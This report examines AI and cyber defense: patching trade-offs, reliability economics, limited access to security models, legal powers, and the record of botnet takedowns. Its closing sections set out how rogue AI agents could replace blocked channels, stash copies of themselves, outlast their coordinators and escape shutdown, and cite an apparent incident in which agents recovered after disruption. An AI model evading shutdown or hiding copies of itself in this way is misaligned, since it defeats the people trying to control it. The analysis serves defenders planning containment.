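In September 2026, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained why defenders can't use AI agents as freely as attackers do. His post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that attackers face only technical problems, whereas "all defensive problems are political problems."

An attacker mostly needs to know whether an exploit works and how to avoid detection. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports Chismon's argument that agents do well at such work because the results are clear. Defenders rarely get such a clear signal. A quiet month may mean that the defenses worked, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder is hiding.

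Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off every employee who works from home, while a failed exploit does the attacker little harm. Chismon writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's systems and a defensive mistake that does the same. He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

Casey Ellis, who founded the security company Bugcrowd, argues in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (2026) that if an attacker launches 1,000 attempts and 997 fail, the other three still succeed. A defender has to get a change past compliance reviews, procurement rules and people in several time zones, and one bad patch can stop payroll from running.

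Extra compute shortens only part of this process. In 2025, organizations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully. As a hypothetical example, if analysis took three of those days and approvals, testing and waiting for a convenient time to restart machines took the other 40, instant analysis would save only 7% of the total. Halving the other 40 days would save almost half. In *Dichotomies* (2026), Ellis expects a similar gap between writing software and putting it into use. He writes that AI could rewrite much of today's deployed software within 18 months, but that nobody could practically put it all into use in that time.

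Chismon suggests beginning with low-risk tasks, such as summarizing reports of new threats for human analysts. The criteria in the NCSC's framework for automated actions are reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A compute majority can quickly take over the actions that are safe by these criteria, but owners will probably keep control of the riskier ones for longer.

### When patching causes an outage

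Between November 11 and 17, 2026, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the patching of flaws that AI had found.

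The NSA has far more security expertise than most organizations, so its outage suggests that skill alone does not make fast patching safe. But the evidence covers only one of the outages. The government and the companies said they had no sign that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its own outage. National Review's *Battle of the Bots* (2026) describes a podcast on which one host still expected AI to leave cybersecurity "mostly solved", while another expected "an endless war".

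In July 2024, before the current rush to patch, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a larger failure, crashing about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate. Automatic updates can protect or break every customer's machines at once.

Suppose a company installs 100 patches a month. An untested patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage, and two weeks of testing cuts that to 0.1%. The company can expect one outage a month if it installs every patch untested, and one every ten months if it tests them all. If it rushes only the most urgent patch and tests the other 99, it can expect one about every nine months, so patching the most dangerous flaws quickly adds little risk of an outage.

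Delaying a patch to test it also gives attackers more time to break in. If an outage costs $1 million and a break-in costs $10 million, rushing a patch adds $9,000 in expected outage costs. Rushing is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in through that flaw during the two weeks of testing is above 0.09%. Many flaws in machines exposed to the internet probably exceed that threshold. Owners can also use compute to run more tests and lower the risk of an outage, provided they have a realistic copy of their systems to test on.

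### Varian's three cases

Organizations that share a network or a program also depend on one another's efforts. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) compares this to defending a medieval city. If each family guards its own stretch of wall, the city is only as safe as the laziest family makes it. If champions settle the war by single combat, the outcome depends on the best knight. In a war of attrition, it depends on everyone's combined effort.

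The economist Hal Varian turned these three cases into a model. In Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, two organizations put in efforts *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the system they share works with probability *P*(*F*). The effort that counts, *F*, is the sum of the two efforts in the total-effort case, the smaller one in the weakest-link case, and the larger one in the best-shot case. An organization that gains *v* from a working system and pays *c* per unit of effort *x* has an expected payoff of

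*P*(*F*)*v* − *cx*.

Suppose the chance of failure is *e*<sup>−*F*</sup>, the same form as the chance of missing a software flaw in the earlier search model. A bank loses $20 million if the system fails, a hospital loses $5 million, and each pays $1 million per unit of effort. Acting alone, an organization would add effort until another unit was worth just what it cost, at *x* = ln(*v*/*c*), which is 3.0 units for the bank and 1.6 for the hospital.

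| Case | Chance of failure if the bank puts in 3.0 and the hospital 1.6 | What they choose separately | What is best for them jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 1% | Bank 3.0, hospital 0; 5% failure | 3.2 in total; 4% failure |
| Weakest link | 20% | 1.6 each; 20% failure | 2.5 each; 8% failure |
| Best shot | 5% | Bank 3.0, hospital 0; 5% failure | 3.2 from one of them; 4% failure |

Searching shared software for flaws is close to the total-effort case, since it doesn't matter who finds a flaw as long as someone fixes it. The hospital can therefore leave the work to the bank. The resulting loss is small with two organizations but grows with the number that benefit. A hundred banks acting separately would still put in only 3.0 units in total, leaving a 5% chance of failure and an expected loss of $100 million. Another 4.6 units, costing $4.6 million, would cut that loss to $1 million.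 This favors the compute-majority argument, because one large developer could pay for the whole search.

Writing a fix is closer to the best-shot case. If five developers separately patch the same flaw, users need only the best patch, so the other four developers have wasted their effort unless they helped check it. *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability* (2022) also treats a software architect's contribution as best-shot. Defenders gain more from sharing one good design than from each producing a mediocre one.

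Installing the fix is often a weakest-link problem. If an intruder can enter a shared network through any member, the bank gains nothing by patching faster than the hospital. But the bank could pay the hospital to do more. Raising the hospital's effort from 1.6 units to 2.5 would cost the hospital about $920,000 and save it $600,000 in expected losses. The bank could cover the difference of about $320,000, raise its own effort to match, and still have a net gain of more than $1 million.

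Defenders can also make the weakest link matter less by separating networks. If a break-in at the hospital cannot spread to the bank, the bank's safety depends on its own effort again. Separating networks takes little compute, though it may cut connections that both organizations use every day.

### Trailing-edge organizations

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that debates about whether AI favors attack or defense leave out most companies. It describes "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have small security staffs and struggle to install patches promptly. It cites British government figures showing that 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained any staff in cybersecurity in the previous year.

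Many of these organizations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to change this by doing more of the attackers' work, letting less skilled people attack, and making culprits harder to identify.

An extension of Varian's model shows why cheaper attacks could matter so much. It compares each side's cost per unit of effort with what that side has at stake. The hospital pays $1 million per unit to protect $5 million, a ratio of 0.2. If an attacker pays $1 million per unit for a $2 million ransom, its ratio is 0.5, and it gives up because the hospital has more reason to keep going. If AI cuts the attacker's cost tenfold, its ratio falls to 0.05, and the hospital has to defend as hard as it can. AI could restore the hospital's advantage by cutting the hospital's costs tenfold too, but the hospital would have to adopt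 the tools.

An organization with money and warnings can still fail to defend itself. In March 2017, the credit agency Equifax received an alert about a flaw in software it used and patched most of its systems within days, but it missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice them. An earlier audit had told the company to automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its systems, but it had not done so. Murphy and Stone think AI could have found the forgotten server, though Equifax would first have had to install that AI and act on its findings.

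The WannaCry worm of 2017 also exploited slow patching. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, yet the worm caused more than $4 billion in losses while collecting about $250,000 in ransom. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped it, argues in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that attackers have used automation for decades and that known defenses, without AI, can stop even the fastest attacks. If he is right, most trailing-edge organizations need less new compute than the argument assumes, but they still have to put those defenses in place.

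Murphy and Stone recommend five first steps for these organizations:

- Give one senior person the authority to make security changes, even over other business priorities.
- Check suppliers' security records before buying from them.
- Measure how long patches take to reach every affected machine.
- Use AI to review the organization's own code, starting with services exposed to the internet.
- Keep a complete list of machines and software.

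One proposal is for governments to subsidize security audits for small firms, fund new defensive technology, and let people sue companies that lose their data through unreasonable security practices. The law would also set a minimum standard of care. Varian's analysis supports combining lawsuits with such a standard, because he found that weakest-link problems generally need a negligence rule, under which only those who fall below the standard pay damages.

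In the example, the standard would be 2.5 units. If the hospital stayed at 1.6 and had to cover the bank's losses as well as its own, it would face expected costs of $6.6 million. Meeting the standard would cost it $2.9 million, including its remaining risk. But a hospital that could not pay $20 million would have less reason to meet the standard. Subsidies would suit small firms better because, as Murphy and Stone acknowledge, these firms may not respond to the threat of lawsuits.

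The surge in attacks that Murphy and Stone predicted took longer to appear than some of their language suggested. Martin wrote in September 2026 that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks yet observed. The NCSC has since reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks on known weaknesses, which fits Murphy and Stone's argument better. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed.

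### Who gets the strongest models

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting access to their best hacking models. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by offering Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. The new members included power, water, telecom and healthcare organizations, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

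Anthropic then split its strongest model into two products. It released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to vetted partners, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the November versions still share one underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky cybersecurity and biology work. Security teams can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

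*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50. At that price, reading the 88-million-token attack log from the Hugging Face example would cost about $700, plus the cost of the model's answers. Many small organizations could pay that, but fewer have someone who can apply for access, connect the model to their systems and act on its findings.

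Other conditions may exclude some defenders who could use the model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the company keeps data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, which may concern an organization with confidential records. Some customers in the verification program can avoid this. Access can also depend on politics, so a defender abroad cannot assume that its supplier's government will always let it use the model. Anthropic at one point made Mythos 5 unavailable, then restored access for a set of US organizations after the US government lifted export controls.

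OpenAI runs a security initiative called Daybreak and a trusted-access program for defenders, which admitted Hugging Face only after the July attack. The company's $1.2 million search of Linux shows what a large project can cost.

Glasswing has about 200 members, far fewer than the 10 million poorly defended networks assumed earlier. But when Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected from it, so these programs can protect far more organizations than they have as members. They do much less for a factory's custom software, or for owners who never install updates. In BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, Britain's intelligence agency GCHQ calls the divide between organizations that can adopt AI for defense and those that cannot the biggest emerging risk.

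Admitting everyone would make it more likely that an attacker gets access through a member. If each member had a 0.1% chance a year of leaking its access, a program with 200 members would have an 18% chance of at least one leak a year, and one with 10,000 members would almost certainly have one. The companies could close a leaked account once they noticed. Restricting access also protects less as open-weight models catch up. Once attackers can download an equally good model, keeping a small hospital out of the program does little to stop them and leaves the hospital less able to defend itself.

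### What the law lets defenders do

Even a defender with the best model usually needs permission to use it on someone else's machine. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act make unauthorized access a crime, and neither has a general exception for a victim who breaks into the attacker's server or a stranger who installs a patch. A company that found flaws in 10 million networks could warn the owners, but could not legally log in and fix the flaws without permission.

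The table gives the usual position in the United States and Britain.

| Who | What they may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Private firm | Monitor, patch and disconnect its own machines; suspend customers who break its terms | Needs permission to enter other people's machines |
| Police | Investigate, seize servers, and enter machines with a warrant or other legal authority | Usually need other countries' help to act abroad |
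| Army | Disrupt foreign attackers' systems on government orders | International law, and tight limits on domestic policing |
| Security service | Enter computers secretly to gather intelligence and, in some cases, disrupt threats | Warrants, oversight, and a possible wish to keep watching the attacker |
| Government | Order its own agencies to patch, regulate critical industries and sanction attackers | Needs legal powers to compel private owners |

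Hostile agents can ignore all of these limits. Responding to an attack that crosses several countries may require several legal processes. Police use court orders to take over some criminal networks, but a judge has to approve each request no matter how much compute the police have.

Supporters of the compute-majority argument can answer that the law matters least where most of the compute is, because the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute can shut down agents on their own hardware without a warrant, subject to their contracts. Owners can also give permission in advance, as people already do when they turn on automatic updates and let a software maker change their machines. The hard cases are old servers, home routers and custom systems that no supplier maintains.

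Britain's planned Cyber Shield is meant to arrange cooperation before an attack. It would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* says "red" agents would look for weaknesses while "blue" agents defended against threats. Organizations could adopt approved tools and share intelligence, as teiss reports in *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence*. Owners, government bodies or regulators would set the limits within which the agents act, according to Computer Weekly. The scheme could replace thousands of separate negotiations with one set of rules, but Chismon acknowledges that nobody has yet made autonomous defensive actions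 safe enough to deploy.

Ellis reports that several jurisdictions are discussing broader powers under laws modeled on letters of marque, the licenses that once let private ships attack a government's enemies. Japan passed a law in 2025 that lets police and the Self-Defense Forces enter and disable servers used in serious attacks, normally after an independent body approves.

Ellis also describes a debate about whether defenders should be able to remove intruders and patch machines in wartime without the owners' cooperation. An unpatched router can help an attacker reach thousands of other people, so an owner who refuses a patch can put others at risk. But a stranger who installs the wrong patch could shut down the hospital they meant to protect, and the hospital's staff might not know whom to call.

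## What botnet and malware takedowns achieved

Police and technology companies already remove hostile software from machines they don't own, usually under court orders. Their main targets are botnets, which attackers direct through command and control channels that carry instructions out and stolen data back. A takedown is a coordinated operation that cuts attackers off from those channels. The record of takedowns is the closest real-world test of the sixth premise, that defenders can remove hostile agents. The test favors defenders, who usually had far more money, staff and computers than the attackers.

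### Six steps and how they fail

A complete takedown has six steps, and few operations manage all of them.

Investigators first map the network by taking apart copies of the malware (hostile software) and watching which servers it contacts. A server they miss can keep the network running. In October 2020, Microsoft tried to shut down TrickBot, which had infected more than a million computers since 2016, often as a first step toward installing ransomware. Microsoft reported that it had found 69 servers and disabled 62. The operators then added 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those. Eight of the 128 servers remained, and TrickBot continued to operate.

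Investigators also need legal authority in each country where they want to seize servers or domains (web addresses). Operators can respond by moving to places where courts and companies cooperate less. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied police action against websites that sell cyberattacks to the public in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Of the domains police seized in December 2022, 88% had a US registrar, compared with 69% in the next round less than five months later, though that round covered only 13 domains.

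Police try to seize all of an operator's control channels at once, because an operator who keeps one can use it to connect the infected machines to new servers. On May 19, 2025, US authorities seized two domains that customers used to log in to Lumma, a password-stealing program. The operators announced three replacements the next day, and the authorities had to seize those too.

Infected machines keep trying to get instructions after a seizure. Defenders redirect them to a server they control, called a sinkhole, which records which machines connect and sends back nothing harmful. This is hard if the malware can contact many domains. Machines infected with the Conficker worm tried 250 new algorithm-generated domains every day, and defenders had to block them all because the attackers needed to register only one. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that two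 small errors in March 2009 let the attackers reach some of the machines and install a version that drew on 50,000 domains a day. If defenders miss one domain in every 10,000, attackers get an opening about once every 40 days when the daily list has 250 domains, and about five times a day when it has 50,000.

Some networks have no central server to replace. In Sality, a botnet that began in 2003, infected machines passed instructions to one another. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, describes how CrowdStrike put false entries into the machines' contact lists. This cut off more than 15,000 computers from one another and from the operator.

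Defenders who take control of a botnet's communications can sometimes use them to remove the malware from infected computers. After police took over the Emotet botnet in January 2021, they used its servers to send an update that deleted the malware three months later. In August 2023, the FBI redirected traffic from the Qakbot botnet to servers that sent infected computers a command to download an uninstaller. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes a court-authorized removal of malware from more than 100 servers.

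An uninstaller doesn't necessarily fix the weakness that let the malware in, or remove other malware already on the machine. In December 2023, the FBI deleted malware used by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, from hundreds of US home and office routers, most of which were too old to receive security updates. Prosecutors warned that restarting a router would undo the protection the FBI had added.

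The last step is to arrest the operators, who often live in countries that won't hand them over. US prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev in 2014 with running the GameOver Zeus botnet, which stole banking passwords. A decade later he had still not been arrested, despite a $3 million reward. Operators who stay free keep their source code, their skills and often their customers.

### Networks that came back

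The table lists the main cases before the most recent police campaigns. The machine counts are not strictly comparable because some cover a single moment and others cover several months or years.

| Target | Takedown and main partners | Machines | What happened afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | From early 2009: Microsoft, domain registries, security companies and researchers | Millions | Attackers abandoned it, but nearly a million machines were still infected six years later |
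| GameOver Zeus | June 2014: FBI, Europol and about ten countries | 500,000 to 1 million | A new version appeared within six weeks |
| TrickBot | October 2020: Microsoft and telecom companies | More than 1 million since 2016 | Kept running until its operators retired it in early 2022 |
| Emotet | January 2021: eight countries, with Europol | 1.6 million in about nine months | Returned after ten months |
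| Qakbot | August 2023: the United States and six European countries | 700,000 | New infection attempts within four months |
| Volt Typhoon's router botnet | December 2023: FBI | Hundreds of US routers | The group tried to rebuild and later built another network |
| Lumma | May 2025: Microsoft, the United States, Europol and Japan | 394,000 in two months | Activity was near its old level by July |

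TrickBot's survival helped undo the Emotet takedown. Emotet used to install TrickBot on the machines it infected. In November 2021, machines infected with TrickBot began installing Emotet, which gave Emotet's operators a working botnet again without having to find new victims one by one. Over the following months, the network company Lumen counted about 130,000 machines infected with Emotet, less than a tenth of the earlier total.

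Qakbot's operators changed their methods after the takedown deprived them of 700,000 machines. An indictment that US prosecutors unsealed in May 2025 alleges that the group's leader, Rustam Gallyamov, kept operating without the botnet. His associates allegedly flooded employees' inboxes with unwanted subscription emails, then gained access to their companies by phoning them and posing as technical support staff offering to fix the problem.

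Lumma recovered fastest, within about two months. The publication of its alleged members' personal details later in 2025 probably hurt it more than the takedown did. The security company Trend Micro reported that activity then fell and that customers moved to competing products. One of these, StealC, became a police target the following year.

### Operation Endgame's repeated rounds

Since 2024, police have tried to keep disrupting cybercrime through Operation Endgame, which the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust coordinate. It targets the programs that give ransomware gangs their first access to a victim, including loaders, which install other malware, and stealers, which collect passwords.

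| Round | Main targets | Servers | Domains | People and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | TrickBot, Bumblebee and others | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | Four arrests |
| May 2025 | Qakbot, TrickBot, DanaBot and others | About 300 | 650 | 20 arrest warrants, €3.5 million seized |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | Over 1,000 | 20 | One arrest |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 | 142 | €41 million frozen |
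| November 2026 | StealC, Gootloader, CastleRAT | 235 | 257 | No arrests |

Fortune (2024) reported that Europol promised more rounds when police announced the four arrests in 2024. TrickBot and Qakbot were still among the targets in May 2025, according to Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*. Albanian Daily News' *Operation ENDGAME Strikes Again* reports that the 2025 round also targeted groups that had emerged since the 2024 takedowns. DanaBot resurfaced after the 2025 round, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*.

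StealC is the clearest test of whether repeated takedowns work. In the first two weeks of May 2026, Microsoft linked StealC and Amadey, a loader often used with it, to more than 140,000 infected computers, according to Operation Endgame's website. Police struck both in mid-June in a round of Operation Endgame (Eurojust, *Operation Endgame continues*, 2026). Less than five months later, StealC's operators had rebuilt enough for police to dismantle another 102 servers (Otto, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, 2026).

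The second operation was quick by the standards of international policing. German investigators traced the rebuilt network to Virtualine, a hosting company that the FBI had seized in October (Martin, 2026, *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*). Carsten Meywirth, who heads the cybercrime department of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, said that anyone who rebuilds "leaves new leads that we will pursue." Operators who rebuild have to rent new servers and tell customers where to find them, and each step can expose them.

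But if an ordinary server costs $100 a month, StealC's operators could replace all 102 for about $10,000 a month. The nine countries in the November round must together have spent far more than that. Freezing €41 million in June probably raised the criminals' costs more than seizing servers did, assuming the money was theirs to spend.

Gootloader was a harder target. Dutch police say it long evaded them because its makers kept developing it (Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026)). It reached victims through hacked websites that offered fake legal documents. Police cleaned 681 of these websites in November, the first takedown on this scale in Gootloader's eight years of activity. The US Department of Justice says Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and led to about $28.8 million in ransomware losses among 44 US victims.

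None of these figures measures how much crime the operations prevented. A count of seized servers can rise because the previous takedown failed and the operators rented replacements. Two academic studies measured effects more directly.

### Conficker after six years

Conficker is useful for studying cleanup because its creators lost control of most of the botnet early and then abandoned it, so owners could clean their machines with almost no interference. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries using sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014. Since one machine can appear under many internet addresses in a week, they counted the addresses that appeared each hour and tracked how that number changed.

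Infections kept rising until around the end of 2010, about two years after Microsoft released the patch. They then fell by 37% a year in the median country, with rates ranging from about 23% to more than 50%. At the median rate, the number of infected machines halves every year and a half, and takes about ten years to fall by 99%.

In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected. Some of the drop in infections may therefore have come from people buying new computers. Owners of infected machines seem to have been slower than average to upgrade.

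Several countries had set up national centers to help clean up infected computers. Germany's center identified infected customers, warned them through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a call center. Asghari and his co-authors found no sign that countries with such centers cleaned up faster. If the centers had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one they saw would arise by chance about half the time. Because so few countries ran centers, the study could have missed a modest benefit. German staff also said much of their country's response to Conficker came before the center opened.

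Internet providers may also have ignored the infections because nobody controlled the botnet any more. That would have been a mistake, because a machine left infected is likely to be open to the next attacker. Around 15% of the internet addresses in GameOver Zeus's sinkhole records also appeared in Conficker's. The overlap falls to 6% when the records are compared day by day, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

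Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and that others' machines were soon reinfected with the worm. More compute would not have changed this, because defenders already had the patch, the removal tools and a list of addresses. The researchers favor automatic updates that reach every machine, including those running pirated software. Countries with high piracy rates had several times as many infections per vulnerable computer at the peak.

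Cleanup can go faster at first. US prosecutors reported that GameOver Zeus infections fell by 31% in about six weeks after the June 2014 takedown. But these early gains probably came from owners who were easiest to reach. The sinkhole still recorded nearly 1.9 million addresses over six weeks at the end of that year.

### Six weeks of fewer attacks

Vu and his co-authors studied the market for booters, websites that let customers pay a few dollars a month to flood someone else's connection with traffic in a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. On December 14, 2022, police seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On May 5, 2023, they seized the domains of 11 booters, nine of which they had already hit in December.

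Some of the researchers worked with the police and had been testing and ranking the booters every week. They also hosted the page that visitors to the seized sites saw, so they could count those visitors. To measure attacks, they compared four sources covering two years: two networks of decoy machines, alerts from the security company NETSCOUT, and the totals that 207 booters published of their own attacks. They then used a statistical model to separate the effect of the seizures from trends and seasonal changes.

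| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40% | No significant change |
| Duration of effect | At most about six weeks | None measured |

The returning sites had lost most of their customers, with traffic to their new domains 80–90% below that of the old ones. Yet the number of attacks recovered, probably because customers found other suppliers. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds of takedowns.

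Even the six-week effect may be an overestimate. DDoS attacks often dip around Christmas, and the model could not fully separate that dip from the effect of the December seizures. Vu and his co-authors treat their estimate as an upper limit.

If a takedown cuts attacks by a fraction *f* for *d* weeks and police repeat it every *i* weeks, the average reduction is *fd*/*i*. With a 30% cut lasting six weeks and about 20 weeks between rounds, as in this case, attacks fall by an average of 9%. To keep them down by 30%, police would need a new round every six weeks, each as effective as the first. The May round suggests that repeated seizures lose their effect, because the operators who remain are the most committed and best prepared. Operators took a median of eight hours to get a newly registered domain working in December and two hours in May.

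Fear may have deterred some operators more than the seizures did. Twenty-three of the 48 booters never came back, and one operator called the income risky and unsustainable in a chat. An earlier British campaign had a longer effect. In 2017 and 2018, police spent only a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning that DDoS attacks are illegal. For six months, until the advertisements stopped, attacks on British targets stayed flat while attacks elsewhere rose.

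### Mostly suppression, after long preparation

Defenders with far more resources than their targets usually suppressed them instead of eliminating them. They did take some networks from their owners permanently. Conficker's creators never regained control of most of their network, and the original GameOver Zeus network did not return to its old strength. But botnet operators often started again, or others took over their customers. TrickBot ended when its operators abandoned it, more than a year after Microsoft's operation against it.

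Even temporary suppression has value, because ransomware gangs do most of their damage one victim at a time. If Emotet infects nobody for ten months, hospitals and companies avoid the ransomware attacks that would have followed. Police can also use the time to warn victims. In November 2026, they recovered about 6.4 million stolen credentials from more than 40,000 victims, who could change their passwords before criminals used the stolen ones.

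Preparation took much longer than the operations themselves.

| Target | Preparation | How soon attackers returned |
|---|---|---|
| Emotet | 29 months from the start of the German investigation | 10 months |
| First Endgame round | About two years of Eurojust support | Successor groups within a year |
| DDoS-for-hire sites, second round | Under five months after the first | 42 hours (median) |
| StealC, second round | Under five months after the first | Not yet known |

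Sality took even longer to disrupt. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that it had as many as a million infected machines at its peak. When defenders disrupted it on August 31, 2026, it was 23 years old and had shrunk to just over 15,000 machines. CrowdStrike called it the most complex botnet takeover it had carried out. Yet the company estimated that Sality's main scheme in recent years had earned at least $150,000, enough to support one criminal with few expenses. That sum would rent fewer than nine AI chips for a year. The operator is still free, so it is uncertain whether Sality is gone for good.

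Supporters of the compute-majority argument can reply that AI would shorten this preparation. Much of the work on Sality was reverse-engineering, or working out how a program functions without its source code, and AI models are already good at that. *Wie Ermittler mithilfe von KI 200 Server von Cyberkriminellen lahmlegen konnten* (Schurter, 2026) reports that investigators used AI in the June 2026 Endgame round. If analysis takes 18 months of a two-year investigation and AI makes it ten times faster, the investigation would still take about eight months, six of them for court orders and coordination. StealC's second takedown suggests that police can also move faster against a target they already know, but even five months is about 30 times the five days in the earlier growth example.

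### How AI agents differ from botnets

An infected computer in a botnet follows its operator's commands and does little without them. A hostile AI agent can also do the operator's job: it can notice that defenders have blocked a channel, work out why, and write a replacement. Conficker's developers needed weeks to raise the number of domains it generated each day from 250 to 50,000, a change that a capable agent could probably write in an afternoon.

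The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a small example of AI agents recovering from a similar disruption. Without setting out to stop the agents' messages, OpenAI erased them when it rebuilt its package server, much as a takedown removes a command-and-control server. Agents found new channels within about a day of the restart, similar to the booters' median return time in December 2022. Some agents also kept running for more than a day after their main coordinators stopped. A botnet's machines usually sit idle once they lose their controller, but agents that can plan for themselves may continue.

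Agents could also prepare for a takedown. Some booter operators kept spare domains ready, and an agent could do the same with cloud accounts, stolen passwords and copies of itself. The 10-terabyte model from the earlier example fits on a single large hard drive. If an agent had hidden a copy of itself with a storage company, seizing all its chips would stop it from running but would not delete that copy. A person or another running copy would still have to start it again.

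Agents are at a disadvantage to botnets because they need more powerful chips. The routers that Volt Typhoon used have far too little memory for a capable model, and ordinary computers are only slightly better. Suppose each of Sality's 15,000 machines could spare 8 gigabytes of memory. Storing the 10-terabyte model would take 1,250 of them, so the whole botnet could hold 12 copies. Home connections would limit each copy to fewer than 80 tokens a second, for a total of under 1,000. The 20 rented servers in the earlier example might produce 15,000 tokens a second. Even a million infected computers, the top estimate for GameOver Zeus, would produce only about four times as much as those servers.

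For now, an agent that needs a frontier-sized model has to run it on data-center hardware or use someone else's hosted model. Infected home computers can hide the agent's traffic and give it ways into other networks, but they can do little of the model's computation. Defenders who find the few servers running the model can therefore disable the agent without cleaning thousands of infected machines, which took years with Conficker. Agents will depend less on these servers as open-weight models improve, because a smaller model could run on individual machines.

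Those servers are also expensive to replace. The 160 chips in the earlier example cost about $2.8 million a year, compared with roughly $120,000 for StealC's 102 servers at the assumed price. A criminal gang with that much money could start again elsewhere. A rogue agent that had to earn the money would lose its income and its ability to work when its chips stopped. Customers waiting for a new supplier probably revived DDoS attacks after the police seizures, but a rogue agent would have no such customers.

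Arrests and fear would not work on a rogue agent as they did on some booter operators, though they could still deter people who misuse AI or rent servers to a rogue agent. The harm might also come suddenly. Police can call an operation a success if ransomware falls by a third for a few months, because there are fewer victims each month. That standard is too low for an agent that could use one surviving copy to attack a power grid or build up its strength for years. Defenders would need to find every running copy of such an agent, whereas most botnet takedowns did not require them to find every infected machine.

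## Finding and shutting down AI agents that have spread

An agent that can rebuild itself from one copy leaves defenders little room for error. They have to recognize that it is loose, find the hardware it runs on, cut off its power, money and network access, revoke its credentials, check for surviving copies, and restore services safely. Different people control different steps, and spare compute helps with some much more than others.

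| Step | Who can act | What spare compute adds |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize that an agent is loose | AI developers, cloud companies, victims' security staff | Monitoring of more agents and logs |
| Find its hardware | Cloud companies, internet providers, police | Fast searches of records |
| Cut power, money and network access | Data center operators, banks, internet providers, courts | Very little |
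| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them | A fuller list of what the agent took |
| Check for surviving copies | Machine owners, storage companies, police | Searches of machines that owners open to inspection |
| Restore services | Owners and their suppliers | Tests of backups and rebuilt systems |

### Recognizing that an agent is loose

Developers usually have the best chance of noticing a rogue agent first, because they can read their models' written reasoning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming, manipulation and deception. A developer can look for these in a model's transcripts, but a hospital that sees only a strange login may mistake the agent for an ordinary criminal.

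After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began requiring staff to pause any activity that an AI monitor reports as dangerous unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). A 30-minute delay is acceptable against the agents in the earlier growth example, which grow by only about 3% in that time. A false alarm that idles 10,000 chips for two hours costs about $40,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

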